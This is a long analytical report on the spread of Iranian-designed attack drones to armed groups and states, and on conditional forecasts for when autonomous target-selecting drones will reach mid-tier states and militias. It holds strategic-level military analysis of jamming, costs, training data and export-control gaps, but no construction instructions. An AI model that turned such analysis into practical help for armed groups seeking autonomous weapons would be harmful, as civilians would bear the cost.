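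There is much less evidence of the weapons themselves. In July 2025 Conflict Armament Research had seen no evidence that al-Shabaab had one-way attack drones, according to ADF Magazine's *Drone Transfers Between Houthis and Somali Terror Groups Threaten Region* (2025). Thirteen months later, The Century Foundation's follow-up study of the Houthis in Africa still found no sign that al-Shabaab had obtained or used the advanced weapons it wanted, according to The National's *Houthis developing arms-smuggling networks in Africa* (2026).

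Two years without a drone attack is not surprising, since Hezbollah took ten years to go from one working aircraft to regular armed use. The relationship may also fail, as the Houthis' partnership with the Afar, a people of Eritrea, Ethiopia and Djibouti, did. Between 2016 and 2024 the Houthis trained around 150 Afar men and sent some of them to the front in Yemen. The partnership collapsed after the Houthis killed the Afar leader for organising a strike in protest at how many of his men were fighting there.

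### Two sets of attack drones in Sudan

Civil war broke out in Sudan in 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force. In July 2025 the army's arms manufacturer displayed a one-way attack drone, the Safaroog, at a fair in Istanbul. It looks almost identical to Iran's Ababil-T, which the Houthis build as the Qasef-2K. Fenix Insight's *Safaroog*, an entry in a munitions database, says the similarity could indicate Iranian support.

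The Century Foundation suspects that the Houthis helped, and cites several sources who say that Houthi engineers went to Sudan to teach drone production alongside Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The drone's shape is not enough to tell whether they did, because Sudan had an agreement with Iran until the mid-2010s to build its own version of the Ababil-3, so Iran could have supplied the newer design directly. The Century Foundation's argument about parts is stronger. Sudan's army can import dual-use components more easily than the Houthis can, and could send some on to Yemen, reversing the usual direction of supply.

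The army had apparently used the drone already. In September 2025 military sources said that the Safaroog had played a pivotal role in fighting in Kordofan and Darfur, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's army, RSF escalate conflict with advanced drone warfare* (2025). The sources were on the army's side and had reason to praise a home-made weapon. The Century Foundation treats battlefield use of the Safaroog as a warning sign of a new drone-producing ally. If the sources were right, that sign appeared months before the foundation published its ladder in June 2026.

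Arab News' *How foreign-backed drones are fueling atrocities in Sudan and prolonging conflict* reports that the RSF has Chinese-made delta-winged attack drones with a range of up to 1,700 kilometres. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, says only supply from Abu Dhabi can explain the RSF's new arsenal. The Emirates denies arming the RSF. In February 2026 the Yale lab counted at least 85 objects consistent with loitering munitions at two sites in Nyala, a city the RSF holds (Sudan Tribune's *Yale lab identifies dozens of suicide drones in RSF-controlled Nyala* (2026)). Satellite images can show the objects' shape and size but not whether they carry a camera or a data link.

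If the reports about the RSF are correct, an armed group can now get long-range one-way attack drones without any link to Iran. The RSF apparently needed a wealthy sponsor and a Chinese manufacturer, whereas the Houthis had needed Iranian designs and Lebanese teachers.

| Holder | Drone | Route | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | LUCAS | Copied from captured Shaheds | Confirmed by the US military |
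| China | Feilong-300D | Norinco design, reportedly based on the Shahed | The drone exists; no confirmed sale |
| Venezuela | Mohajer-2 and Mohajer-6 | Assembly under Iranian agreements | Well established, but not Shaheds |
| Sudan's army | Mohajer-6 | Flown in from Iran | Well established |
| Sudan's army | Safaroog | Local production with Iranian or Houthi help | The drone exists; the helper is uncertain |
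| RSF | Chinese-made delta-winged drones | Allegedly through the Emirates | Satellite images and expert claims |
| Al-Shabaab | None seen | Houthi training | Several accounts of training, no weapon |
| Iran | Geran-2 | Unknown | One marked drone |
| Taliban | Shahed-101 | Iran or Russia | Unverified claim |

### What the conflict data count

ACLED's count of drone incidents grew more than 400-fold between 2016 and 2025, but it is a poor measure of how many actors have drones, because much of the increase comes from the war in Ukraine. ACLED also counts events rather than aircraft. The 58,000 events it recorded in 2025 must represent many times that number of flights, since Russia alone launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys that year, and both armies flew large numbers of smaller drones at the front.

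Counts for a single country can also differ. ACLED found that drone attacks in Sudan rose by 81 per cent in 2025 and killed at least 2,670 people, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Sudan Tribune, also citing ACLED, reports a 70 per cent rise, from 277 strikes to 472, and a death toll that implies about 1,760 killed in 2025. ACLED revises its records as new reports arrive, which may explain the gap. Both sets of figures show a sharp increase in attacks, but neither would support a precise forecast.

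The data cannot be used to identify autonomous targeting, because a drone strike is recorded the same way whether a pilot, a planner or software picked the target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting from the year before, in which forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had driven back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish four-rotor loitering munition. The panel said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

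The panel did not say that a machine had decided to kill someone, though many news reports treated the incident as the first such case. It listed several kinds of drone as possible attackers, and it did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. An attack without a data link could also have used terminal guidance.

The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the Kargu-2's image processing and machine learning, which made the claim believable. After the report appeared, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had a commercial reason to say so. The evidence supports the presence of a drone that may have been capable of autonomous targeting, but not its use of that ability in an attack.

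### Israel, Iran and other producers

Israel has had an autonomous weapon, the radar-hunting Harpy, for decades and has sold it to several countries, including China in the 1990s. The Harpy can find its targets because air-defence radars emit a distinctive signal. Telling an army lorry from a farmer's lorry in a camera image is much harder for a drone, so the Harpy's long history is little help in predicting how soon other producers' drones will be able to do it.

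Iran may have something similar. Takshashila reports that the jet-powered Shahed-238 has versions with infrared or optical guidance and with radar homing. A radar-homing Shahed would probably meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon for the same reason as the Harpy. An infrared version might only steer towards a heat source at coordinates chosen by a planner. A list of versions is weaker evidence than a recovered seeker, especially from a country that has displayed fake weapons.

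Price could limit the spread of versions with seekers. By some estimates the Shahed-238 sells for up to $1.4 million abroad, and Israel's Harop, a loitering munition with a camera, costs more than $1 million. These prices cover the whole weapon, and the Shahed-238's includes a jet engine and probably a large profit, so they don't show how much the seeker adds. Still, an armed group could buy dozens of ordinary Shaheds for the same money.

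A delivery of Russian drones could give Iran another source of software. Ynet, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Geran-5 has thermal cameras and AI target recognition. Published evidence from wrecks supports only image-based navigation, so even a confirmed delivery would not show that Iran had acquired autonomous targeting.

### The Houthis, Hezbollah and other armed groups

The Houthis have the clearest use for autonomous targeting because they attack moving ships. Their usual method suggests that they lacked it until at least mid-2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities*, armed men in small boats surrounded a ship and drones attacked it until it stopped. The Houthis fired ballistic missiles, which could not hit a moving target, only after that. According to the article, an attack on the cargo ship *Minervagracht* in September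 2025 may show that they had overcome this problem. An anti-ship cruise missile with its own radar could explain that attack equally well, and three months earlier Yemeni forces had seized such missiles on their way to the Houthis.

The lack of reports about Houthi software is only weak reassurance. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) contains no detailed analysis of arms, because the UN had not yet appointed the panel's arms expert.

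A pilot controls Hezbollah's cable-guided FPV drones throughout the flight. The Iraqi militias have launched Shahed-101s mainly at bases and other fixed targets. In Sudan, army sources described the Safaroog as resistant to jamming, but this could be due to a better satellite antenna and is not evidence of target recognition.

Mexican cartels and armed groups in the Sahel, Myanmar and Colombia have mostly used commercial drones that drop explosives, along with some FPV drones. In the cases documented up to 2025, a person chose the target, and no case of autonomous targeting by these groups was well established. The record for 2026 is less settled. Ukrainian technicians identified the autonomous V2U only by comparing several wrecks. Few people examine wreckage so closely in Burkina Faso or northern Myanmar, so a similar drone there could go unnoticed for some time.

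| User or producer | Evidence | Who or what chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | UN panel's description, disputed by the maker | Unknown |
| Israel's Harpy | Long-established weapon | Software, for radars only |
| Iran's Shahed-238 | Published descriptions of versions with seekers | Unknown; a planner in the basic version |
| Houthis | Pattern of attacks on ships | Probably people |
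| Hezbollah | Cable-guided FPV drones | The pilot |
| Iraqi militias | Strikes on fixed sites | Planners, before launch |
| Sudan's army and the RSF | Displayed drones, satellite images | Probably people |
| Al-Shabaab | Reports of training | No attack drone seen |
| Groups in the Sahel, Myanmar and Colombia; Mexican cartels | Piloted commercial drones | The pilot, in cases documented up to 2025 |

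### Cheaper ways to hit a target

Most of these users can do what they want without autonomous targeting. They need only coordinates to hit fixed targets, and near the front, fibre-optic cables already let pilots control drones despite radio jamming. The pilots can tell a tank from a tractor, so users don't have to collect thousands of images to train software to do so.

The cable's advantage depends partly on its price. NORDSINT's *Gone fishing* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a Chinese broker quoted $28 per kilometre of optical fibre, valid for one hour, and later raised the price to $34. The broker blamed the international situation but also had an interest in hurrying the customer, so the quotes may exaggerate the market price. At $34, ten kilometres of fibre costs $340, about as much as the Nvidia computers in Russia's autonomous Molniyas. Forty kilometres costs $1,360, several times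 as much. If fibre stays expensive, software will become the cheaper way to overcome jamming at longer distances, at least for a group that can get the software to work.

A drone guided only by preset coordinates or a cable cannot hit a moving target such as a ship at sea or a lorry 200 kilometres behind the front. A drone with a satellite link can, and LUCAS reportedly has such a link. The RSF's Chinese drones may have one too. Arab News describes them as "guided via satellite links", but that could also mean ordinary satellite navigation. The Houthis have more reason than most to want software that finds targets, because they attack ships far from shore and have no satellites of their own.

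## What would speed or slow the spread of autonomous targeting

By December 2026 nearly all the evidence of software choosing targets in combat came from Russia and Ukraine. How soon other states and armed groups follow depends partly on the factors that shaped the spread of Iranian drones, such as access to teachers and parts and a reason to want the weapon. Other factors apply only to software. Researchers made many forecasts about drones in the 2010s, and later events have shown which failed and why.

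### How the forecasts of the 2010s turned out

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* acknowledged that many scholars and policymakers feared drones would make the world less stable, but it disagreed, as did several other researchers. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. In 2017 CNAS, a Washington think tank, counted more than 30 countries that had armed drones or were developing them, and called further proliferation "inevitable". That was correct, but "inevitable" sets no date, so the forecast was hard to get wrong and is harder to assess than more specific ones.

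| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap weapons that need little reorganisation will spread fastest (adoption-capacity theory) | One-way attack drones reached the Houthis, Iraqi militias, Russia, Sudan's army and the United States | Mostly right | A launch crew needs little more than coordinates |
| Only the richest states will field drones that affect the global balance of power (The Diplomat) | Iran designed the most widely copied attack drone, and Turkey became a major exporter of armed drones | Wrong for regional wars, arguable for the global balance | Iran settled for a cheap, disposable aircraft |
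| Non-democracies will be likelier to obtain armed drones while China exports them (*Who's prone to drone?*) | Iran's state customers fit, but Ukraine and the United States built their own | Right for imports | Some exporters set few conditions |
| Drones will matter little between states until they gain stealth, speed or swarming (Horowitz and colleagues) | Defenders stopped most drones, but Russia and Iran launched thousands and did serious damage | Half right | The low price made heavy losses acceptable |
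| An Iranian drone attack on Saudi Arabia would probably fail (Davis and colleagues) | The 2019 attack temporarily halved Saudi oil production | Wrong | Low-flying weapons got past the defences |
| Armed groups will get better value from mortars and car bombs (The Diplomat) | The Houthis struck Israel from up to 2,600 kilometres away | Wrong for groups that need range | Mortars cannot reach another country's cities |
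| Major powers will mass-produce autonomous weapons, which will then reach armed groups (2015 open letter) | Russia probably uses a few types; no armed group is a confirmed user | Not yet | Cheaper kinds of autonomy do most of the work |
| Only a wealthy, advanced military could build small aircraft that find their own targets (Davis and colleagues) | Russia probably has, and a former minister says Ukraine has tested them | Doubtful | Commercial computers became cheap and powerful |

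The Gillis' largest error was to judge everyone's drones against the Reaper. They wrote in The Diplomat that drones in the hands of poor countries or armed groups "will not promote regional instability or conflict". Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping and Iranian attacks on the Gulf states are hard to reconcile with that claim. They also saw little reason to think that Russia, which had almost no experience with armed drones, would quickly get good at using them. Nine years later, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a single Russian factory was making more than 5,500 attack drones a month.

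Davis and colleagues similarly misjudged Saudi Arabia. But they were right that an expendable drone attacking a fixed target does not need sophisticated technology to find it, which is largely why the Shahed spread.

The sceptics' case is stronger for autonomous targeting than it was for the Shahed, because a drone that picks its own target has to find it first. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) describes air warfare as an enduring competition between hiders and finders. The Shahed avoids this problem by attacking power stations and oil plants, which cannot be hidden. An autonomous weapon has to find targets that may be hidden, using a camera and a small computer. Forecasters who were too sceptical about the Shahed could therefore overcorrect and expect target-finding software to spread just as easily.

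### How long each user took

| | Hezbollah | Houthis | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drone received | By November 2004 | By 2016 | August 2022 |
| First attack with one | About 2006, with regular use by 2014 | 2016 | September 2022 |
| Local assembly | Some time after 2007 | Airframes by April 2018 | April 2023 |
| Own supply chain | Engines and navigation equipment by 2014 | Chinese parts on a large scale from about 2021, with Iranian designs and guidance | 2023–24, with imported electronics |
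| First drone to first attack | About two years | Less than a year | One month |
| First drone to local assembly | Three years or more | About two years | Eight months |

Several of these dates are the latest possible ones. For example, investigators first examined Houthi attack drones in late 2016, but the group may have had them earlier. Hezbollah's early attacks achieved nothing, so the date of its first attack makes its progress look faster than it was.

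The start of Hezbollah's supply chain is harder to date. The Century Foundation says a Canadian cell exposed in 1998 was buying satellite-navigation equipment and night-vision gear for the group's "emerging drone program", but it traces the drone unit itself to the early 2000s. The cell was probably buying for Hezbollah's forces in general, and the drone unit later used the same contacts. A group that already has a network of buyers can start using a new technology sooner than one that has to build a network first.

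Each user built its drone capabilities faster than the one before, for at least two possible reasons. Russia had factories, and the Houthis had teachers who had already solved the problems in Lebanon. Starting later may also have helped. The Century Foundation notes that Hezbollah built its capabilities before the commercial supply chains that helped the Houthis existed. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a user's own advantages from the effect of its starting date. If the date matters most, a group starting in 2027 should be faster than the Houthis were, even if it is less capable.

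Two Russian drones also give a rough idea of how long software advances take. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone, had a simple video tracker for terminal guidance at some point in 2024 or 2025, and Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous versions around Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. That puts the lag between terminal guidance and autonomous targeting at one to two years. The V2U went from carrying modems to carrying no radio in about three months in 2025, but its software may have been ready long before Russia removed the modems.

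### Jamming, its cheaper remedies and air defence

Jamming is the main reason to want any autonomy. It is less clear how strongly jamming encourages autonomous targeting in particular, because simpler functions restore most of the capability that jamming removes.

Image-based navigation can help long-range drones get past jamming without software that selects targets. Suppose that jamming stops 50 of every 100 drones, roughly what a Ukrainian official claimed for some Geran attacks, and that guns and interceptors stop 40 of the remaining 50, so that 10 arrive. If the drones no longer need satellite signals, and guns and interceptors still stop 80 per cent of those they face, 20 arrive. At $35,000 a drone, the attacker's cost per arriving drone falls from $350,000 to $175,000. It would fall further if the gun crews could not keep up with twice as many targets. The drones still fly to coordinates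 that a person chose, and software that selects targets would add nothing against a power station.

At the front, terminal guidance leaves autonomous targeting less room to improve strike success. Where it has raised the share of successful strikes to 70 or 80 per cent, even a perfect system could add only 20 to 30 percentage points. Autonomous targeting would also allow drones to attack vehicles no pilot has seen, and allow an army to launch many drones without a pilot for each. These advantages matter to an army that is short of pilots or wants to hit lorries far behind the front, but they are smaller than the gain from terminal guidance.

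Jamming also encourages remedies that leave people in charge. Russia moved from four-element to sixteen-element satellite antennas in less than two years, and to hit moving targets it put radios on its drones so that operators could steer them. Not everyone can copy the radio network, because it needs many drones in the air at once. Russia launches hundreds a night, but the Houthis could not keep a chain of drones over the Red Sea to attack one ship, and they have no satellites. Users with few drones and distant moving targets therefore have the most to gain from target-finding software, though they are also the least able to develop it.

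Air defence can speed or slow the spread of autonomous targeting, depending on its type. In 2016 the Gillis thought that even "rifle shots and off-the-shelf software" could defeat the drones of the day (The Diplomat). The software is useless against an autonomous drone, which has no radio link to attack, but bullets work as well as before. Attackers have little reason to pay for autonomy against a defender who relies on guns and interceptors. They have a strong reason when the defender relies on jamming, and many states bought jammers because they are cheap to use. Demand for autonomy will therefore vary with what each defender has bought, and it should be weakest against countries that follow Ukraine in building interceptor drones.

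### A patron's decision to teach

Iran's choices about whom to supply mattered most in determining which armed groups got long-range drones, and Iran was often cautious. The Century Foundation reports that Iran kept Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Gaza group, under separate commands with separate funding. Iran may also have encouraged Iraqi groups to split so that none became strong enough to resist its influence.

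A patron has more reason to be cautious about supplying a weapon that chooses its own targets. When a client launches a Shahed at fixed coordinates, someone has chosen the coordinates, and the patron can complain to them. Software that mistook a Chinese tanker for an American one would cause trouble between Iran and its main oil customer, even though nobody had meant to hit a Chinese ship. Iran might still decide that hitting ships was worth the risk. It could also reduce the risk by supplying drones that recognise only a few kinds of target or search only a small area.

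This influence only partly extends to software. Iran could withhold its missiles because few others would supply them, but an armed group can get image-recognition programs without a patron. A patron can still withhold a tested program that already works on military targets, which is much harder to get. The patron must first have such a program, though, and so far Iran has shown no firm evidence of one.

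### Cheap computers and open software

The most obvious thing that would speed the spread of autonomous targeting is that much of the equipment is already on general sale. According to CSIS, the cameras on Russian Gerans range from cheap security cameras to a Chinese model with thermal imaging, a laser rangefinder and built-in computer vision. A manufacturer can now buy recognition software as one feature of an ordinary product, just as Iran bought satellite navigation. People still steered those drones by radio, so the camera is not evidence of autonomous targeting.

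The Century Foundation thinks anyone with a credit card can now buy most drone components and learn the rest from online tutorials. It also expects prices to keep falling, because China is supporting its aerospace industry with the kind of subsidies that made its electric cars and solar panels cheap. Commercial availability carries over to software more directly than any other influence, because the same small computers and free programs work in both warehouse robots and weapons.

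In 2014, Davis and colleagues imagined small drones as "an iPhone with wings" and expected better electronics to matter most in infantry combat. They thought electronics could not change the physics of carrying explosives over long distances. The record so far fits that view. The V2U and the autonomous Molniya fly tens of kilometres and carry small warheads. A cheap computer makes a cheap short-range drone more dangerous, but it does not make it easier to build a drone that can reach another country.

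### Target data and testing

The need for suitable training data is the strongest reason to expect autonomous targeting to spread slowly. Free recognition programs are trained on everyday photographs, which include many lorries but few aerial views of half-hidden rocket launchers in the rain. A user therefore has to collect pictures of its enemy's equipment, check how often the program is wrong, and repeat the work when the enemy changes its camouflage.

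How much data a user needs depends on the target. A large ship on open water is easy to find, so the Houthis could probably manage with a modest number of images, although telling one country's ship from another's would be much harder. A pickup truck carrying fighters through a market is hard to tell from other pickup trucks. Data from Ukraine would be more useful to groups whose opponents drive Soviet-designed vehicles, as many armies in Africa and the Middle East do. A state that holds such data could easily share it, which would considerably shorten development for the recipient.

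A user's tolerance for mistakes matters just as much. An army that answers to courts, allies and its own soldiers has to test before it deploys, while a group that already attacks civilians on purpose can skip most of the testing and learn from its attacks. The least scrupulous users may therefore adopt crude autonomous targeting before better-equipped armies adopt reliable versions, and the crude systems would kill more people by mistake.

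### Skilled people

Hezbollah's drone unit shows that a programme can depend on a few people for many years. The Century Foundation's account of Hezbollah's purchasing and drone work over 26 years includes three members of the Amhaz family from eastern Lebanon. One ran the buying cell in Canada in the 1990s. Another owned a telephone importer that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2014 for obtaining drone engines. Israel killed the third, a specialist in satellite-guided drones, in October 2024.

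Autonomous targeting requires fewer pilots and prevents some of the accidents they cause. Even the American military, with millions of flying hours, traced about 40 per cent of its drone mishaps to human error, Gillis wrote in The Diplomat. But autonomous targeting demands more of a few programmers, who must know both image recognition and the particular aircraft.

Those programmers can work anywhere, and one good program serves every drone of the same type. But a small team is easier to lose than a large one. A workshop can keep making the same airframe after an engineer is killed, while a recognition program that nobody can update gradually stops matching the enemy's vehicles as they change.

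### Learning from combat

Wars have sped up every drone programme since 2004, and copying has been quick. Ukraine repeatedly led in adapting commercial technology and software, but Russia soon adapted and copied its successes, according to CNAS (2024). The Century Foundation notes that each war in which Russia or an Iranian ally used Iranian designs also gave Iran data on how those designs performed against the defences it now faces.

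Autonomy can make it harder for drone makers to learn from failed attacks. Russia put modems on its Gerans partly to learn where Ukraine's defences were, and live cameras later showed operators what went wrong. An autonomous drone without a radio sends nothing back, so if it fails, its makers don't learn whether it failed to recognise a tank, attacked a tractor or was shot down. To find out, they must film the attack from another drone, or keep the radio and lose some of the drone's resistance to jamming. An army that flies hundreds of surveillance drones can easily film its attacks, but a militia that launches a few drones at distant targets mostly cannot, so it should improve more slowly than the Ukrainian and Russian examples suggest.

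### Controls on chips and parts

Export controls on whole drones have a discouraging record. By 2018 the United States had approved the sale of 103 large Reaper-class drones, but only Italy, Spain and Britain had received armed ones, according to the Center for Public Integrity. When the United States and Israel blocked sales to Jordan, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, China supplied them instead. Controls delayed some buyers, but they also helped create a competitor that set fewer conditions.

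Controls on parts did better for a time. German restrictions may have delayed Iran's copy of the Limbach engine by around a decade. Iran could not get that engine elsewhere, but the computers in Russia's autonomous Molniya drones cost a few hundred dollars and sell widely to civilians, and Russia obtains them despite heavy sanctions. American controls on AI chips mostly cover much larger data-centre processors, which are needed to train very large models but not to run a small recognition program on a drone.

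Export controls would do more against tested targeting software and the military images used to develop it than against parts such as engines. Few organisations have this software or these images, and most of those that do are armed forces or their contractors, who already keep secrets. However, a leak would be permanent, because a single copied file can supply every later user. Controls on engines are less vulnerable to individual failures, since customs officers may catch only one engine in ten and still raise the price of the others.

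### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them.

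The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates settled for giving a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

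The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Max Tegmark, who publicised the 2015 open letter, complained that states were content to talk about the issue "for the 14th year" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

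If the experts finish on time, states will decide on the form of the instrument at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and a binding protocol would then need ratification. Binding rules before 2030 are therefore unlikely. States could move faster by negotiating outside the convention, as they did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and Russia is the state most likely to be using autonomous weapons now.

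Compliance would also be harder to check than it was under those treaties. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but two identical-looking drones may differ only in whether the software waits for a person to approve the target, and a user can change that with an update. A treaty could still influence mid-tier states that export weapons and care about their reputation. An exporter that has joined may refuse to sell drones without an approval step, or to sell any drones to a buyer known to pass weapons on. Either refusal would make autonomous drones harder to get for armed groups that depend on a wealthy sponsor and a foreign manufacturer, as Sudan's RSF reportedly does.

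### Where the comparison with Iranian drones breaks down

The main argument for expecting autonomous targeting to spread faster than drones is that recognition software costs almost nothing to copy and can be sent electronically. Each Shahed that Iran sent abroad left Iran with one fewer, and someone had to carry it across a border.

Copied targeting software has to be adapted before it works. A developer has to fit it to a particular camera, computer and flight controller, and the aircraft has to respond quickly enough to what the software detects. Even then, the software works only on the targets, landscapes and weather it was trained on. Russia could use Shaheds in Ukraine a month after delivery because they fly to coordinates, which work the same way everywhere. An armoured vehicle in a Ukrainian treeline, however, looks different from one in the Yemeni mountains. A first copy of the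 software may therefore arrive much faster than an airframe did, but a working version may take about as long.

The cases are also a biased sample, because lags can be measured only for those that succeeded, such as Hezbollah, the Houthis and Russia. The Century Foundation follows seven groups or families of groups that Iran trained or courted seriously. Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and the closest Iraqi militias obtained attack drones, while the Afghan Fatemiyoun, the Pakistani Zainabiyoun and Yemen's southern separatists did not. The true success rate is probably lower than four in seven, since researchers are unlikely to hear of contacts that came to nothing.

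States also fail to build drones, as France did when it tried to build its own Reaper, but a failure may not be final. Turkey had no Predator equivalent of its own in 2016, and it has since sold armed drones to many countries, including Ukraine.

### Conditional forecasts

Few published forecasts give checkable dates. The 2015 open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades", and the first probable combat use came about ten years later. The letter gave no date for when armed groups would have them. The Century Foundation identifies groups to watch but gives no probabilities. ABC News reports that even campaigners for a ban say drones have struck targets independently only in select cases, without a wide rollout.

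The figures below are rough estimates of when each kind of actor will first use, in combat, a drone that picks its own target from camera images. They cover only cases with good evidence, such as recovered hardware, and exclude radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy, which several states have owned for years.

| Actor | Condition | Estimated window for first use | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
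| A mid-tier state with a drone industry | It is fighting an enemy that jams heavily | Late 2027 to late 2029 | 70% by the end of 2029 |
| An armed group with a patron | The patron is a state of that kind | Late 2027 to late 2031 | 40% by the end of 2031 |
| Any armed group without a patron | It relies on commercial parts and free software | Mid-2028 to mid-2038 | 15 to 20% by the end of 2031 |

Russia took one to two years to get from a video tracker to autonomous targeting. At that pace, a mid-tier state that already makes drones with terminal guidance would reach autonomous targeting between late 2027 and late 2028. One that first has to set up production would need about eight months more, the time Russia took to start assembling Shaheds. That extends the window to the second half of 2029.

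The estimate is based on only two cases, the states that have fought under heavy jamming. Russia has probably fielded such a weapon, and Ukraine has tested one, according to a former minister. If both count as successes, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives three in four, because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimate is a little lower than that because Russia and Ukraine have far larger drone industries than most mid-tier states.

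The estimated likelihood that autonomous targeting will spread should rise if drone wrecks recovered outside Ukraine contain a computer and a list of target types but no radio, or if a military tests such a drone against moving vehicles that nobody marked beforehand. It should fall if mid-tier states instead put satellite links on their drones, as the United States did with LUCAS. The estimate would be much lower in peacetime, since a state might develop an autonomous weapon and never use it.

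For a group with a patron, the window starts when the patron has a working weapon. The Houthis attacked with their first drones almost as soon as anyone documented them, and Hezbollah took about two years, so the range runs from late 2027 to late 2031. A patron may also refuse to share. Four of the seven groups that Iran trained or courted obtained attack drones, and multiplying 70 per cent by that fraction gives 40 per cent.

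That estimate covers a finished drone with software that someone else maintains. A group that updated its own software would be doing something closer to local production, which took the Houthis about two years and Hezbollah at least three, possibly many more. Few groups are likely to update their own software before the early 2030s.

The clearest reason to raise the estimate would be a patron using the weapon in combat itself. Repeated hits on moving ships far from any small boats would be another, if the wreckage contained a camera and computer but no radar. Reports that a patron was training a group's programmers as well as its pilots would matter more than a parade of new drones. If al-Shabaab still has no attack drone in 2028, four years after its first recorded meetings with the Houthis, the two-year transfer time is probably too short for groups without an existing drone programme.

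**Groups without a patron.** Precedents for how long these groups take to adopt a new weapon range from about two years to twelve. Sunni insurgents in Iraq had crude armour-piercing bombs by 2007, about two years after Shia militias were reportedly making them. Eugene Miasnikov calculated in 2004 that a few enthusiasts could build a capable drone, and Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with one in 2016. Counting two to twelve years from the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026 gives mid-2028 to mid-2038. If every year in that range is equally likely, the chance of a case by the end of 2031 is about 35 per cent. Investigators would probably miss or fail to prove half of such cases, so the chance of a proven case by then is 15 to 20 per cent.

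The chance that some militia tries autonomous targeting is about twice the chance that outsiders can confirm it. Most attempts would probably be crude. A program that attacks the first vehicle it detects would meet the definition but have little military use. This forecast would be most likely to change if the same recognition program turned up in drone wrecks from unconnected groups. That would mean somebody was selling or leaking a working package, and militias would no longer face the long delay between a technology becoming possible and their being able to use it. If pilots using fibre-optic cable keep hitting their targets, most of these groups will have little reason to try autonomous targeting.
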